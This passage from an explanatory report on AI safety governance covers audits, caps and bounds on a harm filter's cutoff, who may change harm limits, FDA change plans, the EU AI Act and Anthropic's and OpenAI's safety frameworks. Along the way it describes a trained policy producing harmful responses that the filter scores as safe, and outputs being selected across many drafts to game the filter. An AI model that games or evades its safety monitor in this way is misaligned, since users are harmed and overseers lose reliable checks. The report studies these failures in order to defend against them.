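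Constrained training often discourages change in a comparable way. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the standard objective, which subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A held-out test can detect safety hacking if it runs the whole system with the same number of drafts as in deployment. A result for one draft does not carry over to 256, just as a result at one temperature does not carry over to another.

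### Audits, caps and outer bounds

Experiments in simulation or on recorded data have tested personal cutoffs, repaired audit scores and limits on selection. None of them included random audits, caps on each adjustment or a fixed outer bound, so the case for those three defences here is based on how the update rules work.

**Random audits** keep people who might want to distort the evidence from choosing it. Suppose the assistant's online rule counts every user complaint as a harmful response. In 10,000 requests, 100 false complaints would use up half of the 2% allowance. If trained reviewers instead label a random sample of responses, false complaints have no effect on the cutoff. A random sample can also reveal harm that a judge misses.

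The sample has to be unpredictable, or a company could behave better on the cases it expects reviewers to check. Audits also work only for harms that reviewers can recognise. They can tell whether a video breaks a guideline, but not whether a particular user wanted to see it. For that, personal cutoffs are the better defence. (A related idea is to audit the data used to train a reward model, which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists among directions worth exploring.)

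**Caps on each adjustment** slow down manipulation. Suppose the operator recalibrates the assistant's cutoff every week and moves it by at most 0.05. False reports that would have lowered it from 0.7 to 0.4 at once then need six weeks, during which someone may notice them. A group that keeps sending false reports for that long could still get the cutoff to 0.4. The cap also delays the response to real harm. The move from 0.7 to 0.6 that the assistant needed in June would take two weeks, and harm could exceed the limit in the meantime.

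An operator who is mainly worried about harm can cap how much the cutoff loosens, without capping how much it tightens. This preserves the online rule's guarantee on average harm, but it doesn't protect usefulness against false reports, which tighten the cutoff.

**A fixed outer bound** keeps the cutoff within a set range, such as 0.5 to 0.7, so nobody can loosen the filter beyond 0.7 by sending many harmless requests. Tomashevskiy's threshold that never loosens beyond its normal value has such a bound, but he tested it in changing traffic, not against manipulation.

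The lower limit of 0.5 is more of a problem. It keeps the assistant useful when people file false reports, but the guarantee fails if the harm is real and the filter needs a cutoff of 0.3. It therefore makes more sense to treat 0.5 as an alarm than as a hard stop. When the cutoff reaches 0.5, the operator can have reviewers check a random sample of the reported cases. If the reports are false, the operator can discard them and recalculate the cutoff, but if they are true, the cutoff should keep falling.

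Limiting the cutoff's range does not help if training has taught the policy to produce harmful responses that the filter scores at 0.1. Random audits can find these responses, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also argues for fixed checks written in ordinary code. Flattering keywords will not get an email past a rule that blocks any email containing a stored password, but such rules cover only harms that someone has thought to write down.

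## Who may change the harm limit itself?

The defences so far protect a 2% limit, but whoever chose that limit could change it. An operator who raises it to 3.5% escapes the 2% limit just as one who games an audit does, without having to deceive anyone.

### What the data leave open

In June, lowering the assistant's cutoff from 0.7 to 0.6 prevented 130 harmful responses in 10,000 requests. Suppose it also made the assistant refuse 650 more harmless requests, or five for each harmful response prevented. These counts don't settle whether the trade was worthwhile, because that depends on how serious the harm is. Five unanswered questions may be a greater loss than one poor cooking tip, but few people would think them worse than one wrong drug dose. The number of needless refusals per harmful response prevented usually rises as the cutoff gets stricter, because the filter has to block drafts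 that look less and less harmful. Choosing a limit therefore means deciding the most needless refusals worth accepting to prevent one more harmful response.

Statistical methods also can't prevent an operator from choosing the limit after the test. Suppose the assistant gives 25 harmful responses in 1,000 and fails. The exact 95% upper bound on its harm rate is about 3.5%. If the operator then sets the limit at 3.5%, the assistant passes. The claim that its harm rate is within 3.5% is still valid at 95% confidence because the bound doesn't depend on the limit, but if the operator always sets the limit this way, every policy will pass.

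The operator also has an interest in loosening the limit, because it can then release the assistant sooner and turn away fewer customers. Much of the harm, however, falls on users and on people who had no say in the decision.

### When a limit should change

Still, some revisions are justified. There would be reason to lower the limit if doctors found that advice reviewers had marked as mildly harmful was sending people to hospital, or to raise it if the operator found that people the assistant refuses were getting worse advice elsewhere.

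Better measurement is a trickier case. Suppose the operator applied its 2% limit to the verdicts of the earlier judge, which misses 40% of harmful responses but raises no false alarms. A policy exactly at the limit then has a true harm rate of 3.3%. If the operator switches to a judge that misses only 10%, the same policy has a measured rate of 3%. Keeping the number at 2% would tighten the true limit from 3.3% to 2.2%, while raising it to 3% would leave the true limit where it was. The operator can show that such a change is only a change of units by running both judges on the same responses. (Anyone who learns of the first judge's flaw may still ask whether 3.3% was ever acceptable.)

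But an operator can also use any of these reasons as an excuse, and is most likely to look for one just after a policy has failed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once required itself to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities every three months. According to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), it finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality evaluations. That may well be a good reason, but when a company gives a reason just after missing a deadline, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is the real one.

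Fixing the limit forever would avoid this problem but also lock in mistakes. A more practical approach is to settle in advance which changes the operator may make alone, what evidence each change needs, and who decides on the rest.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does roughly this for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally has to file a new marketing submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get approval for a set of future changes at the same time as for the device itself. The plan has three parts:

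- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes and how the device should perform after them.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the acceptance criteria that it must meet.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The test data should be independent of the training and tuning data, and should generally come from different sites. The FDA authorises the plan only if the agency's finding on the device's safety and effectiveness covers every change in the plan. The manufacturer can then make those changes without asking the FDA again.

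Making a change that fails its acceptance criteria would deviate from the plan. A significant change probably needs a new submission if the plan doesn't cover it or if the manufacturer makes it differently than the plan describes. Selling a device after a deviation is generally illegal, and the FDA can have the device seized.

The FDA reissued its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025 and kept the three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

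If the assistant were a medical device, its plan might allow the operator to recalculate the cutoff every month within a range of 0.5 to 0.7, as long as the system passes a fresh safety test at the 2% limit each time. Moving the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.6 would then need no new approval. Raising the limit to 3.5% would change the acceptance criterion, so the operator would probably have to go back to the FDA. Such a plan would separate the cutoff from the harm limit, although the guidance doesn't use those terms.

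Another rule helps prevent many small changes from adding up to a large one that nobody has reviewed. Many devices reach the US market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the FDA compares the new device with the older one as originally authorised, before any changes under the plan. A modified version can serve as the benchmark only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

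The guidance doesn't set how much harm is acceptable. Manufacturers propose the acceptance criteria, and the FDA decides whether they are good enough. The recommendations are not binding, although the law behind them is.

Change plans may suit language models less well, because it is hard to specify every change beforehand when a product accepts open-ended requests and its underlying model, prompts and guardrails can all change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. If it did, the regulator itself would be loosening the standard of evidence, after a public consultation.

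### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, draws a similar line for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Once its rules for these systems apply, a provider will have to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

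A provider could therefore document a rule for adjusting a cutoff during deployment and then apply it. But the Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable without setting numerical harm limits, which leaves the provider to propose a number. For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so there may be no outside approver like the FDA.

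### Developers' own frameworks

Companies that train the most capable models also publish voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Anthropic removed that general rule when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

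Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It commits Anthropic to delaying highly capable models when Anthropic has a significant lead, or when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. The first commitment lapses if the lead disappears.

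Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moves, and the careful company would lose the ability to do safety research. Unlike an argument based on a missed deadline, this one does not depend on how Anthropic's own models performed. But it would justify loosening almost any safety rule in a competitive industry, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes had not yet arisen.

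In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly, but objects that people had relied on the earlier promises and that breaking them makes future coordination harder. In a second post, thezvi adds that Anthropic can change the new policy at any time, so everything depends on trust. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, is milder in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

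Both sides have a point, because they are judging different effects of the limit. A limit that a company will abandon under pressure gives little protection, so admitting that it isn't firm has little direct effect on safety. But a promise also influences what competitors, employees and governments do, and that influence is hard to recover once lost.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar clause. It allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions require more evidence than a simple right to revise, but OpenAI itself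 would judge whether they were met.

### Capability thresholds are not harm rates

These frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model *can do*. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. This threshold has no denominator and no α, so a safety test on 1,000 responses can't show whether a model is below it. This is partly unavoidable, because such harms are too rare for ordinary tests.

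Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Since 2024 it has argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one. The FDA, by contrast, expects manufacturers to fix their acceptance criteria beforehand. Developers can update flexible tests as the field changes, but this flexibility also makes it easier for them to interpret an awkward result in their own favour.

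Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends heavily on definitions. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress becomes at least twice as fast, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one, so if the effective resources behind AI normally grow 9-fold in a year, they would instead grow 81-fold (9²).

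Anthropic revised this definition twice within five months:

| Version | Change to the threshold | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Progress in overall AI capabilities must double, not just researchers' productivity | The earlier wording was ambiguous |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI | The threshold should capture runaway acceleration |

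Both changes rule out readings that would have made the threshold easier to cross. They may also describe the danger better. Anthropic logged both publicly, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the July change among the revisions since the previous report.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of that report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025.

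If that period is the right baseline, the estimate is too uncertain to show whether progress has doubled. Given that doubt, a safety test would treat the threshold as crossed until an upper bound falls below 2. Under Anthropic's wording, the threshold is instead met when Anthropic determines that it is.

On November 10, Anthropic determined that the threshold had been crossed, even under the narrower definition from July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing in which the company based this decision on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The decision counts against the view that the July change was only a way to avoid declaring the threshold crossed.

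### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

One way to limit self-serving revisions is to let an operator tighten a harm limit or a cutoff automatically, but require a fresh held-out test and a named approver before loosening either. A test can show that the assistant meets a 3.5% limit, but someone has to take responsibility for deciding that 3.5% is acceptable. When the operator loosens only a cutoff, the test matters more than the approver because the harm limit stays the same.

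| Change | Evidence needed first | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter cutoff | None | An automatic rule |
| Laxer cutoff within a tested range | None beyond the earlier test | An automatic rule |
| Laxer cutoff outside that range | Fresh safety test at the existing limit | A named person |
| Stricter limit | None, but the policy must then pass at the new limit | The operator |
| Looser limit | Reasons for accepting more harm, and a fresh test at the new limit | A named person who doesn't gain from the change |

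The tested range is needed because the online rule loosens the cutoff slightly after almost every request, and nobody could approve each step.

None of the three arrangements contains the whole rule. The FDA's guidance supports testing and outside approval, but it makes no exception for tightening. Anthropic's policy supports the asymmetry more directly. It allows the company to pause whenever it sees fit, and commits it to "equally or more robust" safeguards over time against weapons that need no new science. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are risky anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. But the policy requires no new test before a threshold changes, and Anthropic may publish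 a new version on the day it takes effect.

Anthropic used its freedom to tighten the limit in November 2026. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development.

Some of the algorithms described earlier, such as performative risk control, also loosen a threshold only after collecting new cases.

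The rule can make a system much less useful, because random variation triggers tightening more easily than it allows loosening. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 of the assistant's responses each month, and the cutoff tightens whenever more than 20 are harmful. With a true harm rate of 1.7%, which is within the limit, this happens in about 19% of months, and the chance of at least one needless tightening in a year is 92%. To return to the old cutoff, the assistant has to pass a safety test at that cutoff, and with 1,000 fresh responses it would pass only 13% of the time. An operator who can't run a much larger test may have to keep the stricter cutoff.

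The operator could instead tighten only when a *lower* confidence bound is above 2%, which requires at least 29 harmful responses in 1,000. The chance of a needless tightening within a year then falls to about 5%. But an assistant with a true harm rate of 2.5% would trigger the rule in only 23% of months instead of 82%, so more users would receive harmful responses before the operator tightened. The needless refusals are probably worth accepting for severe harms, but the lower-bound rule makes more sense for mild ones.

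Automatic tightening is also safe only if a stricter setting does no harm. In software that looks for tumours in scans, a lower cutoff finds more cancers but sends more healthy people for biopsies, so moving the cutoff either way can cause harm. Tightening can also cause harm when it makes an assistant refuse more questions about medication. The operator can set a second limit, on needless refusals, as Han did in training, and require a test and approval before any tightening that would exceed it.
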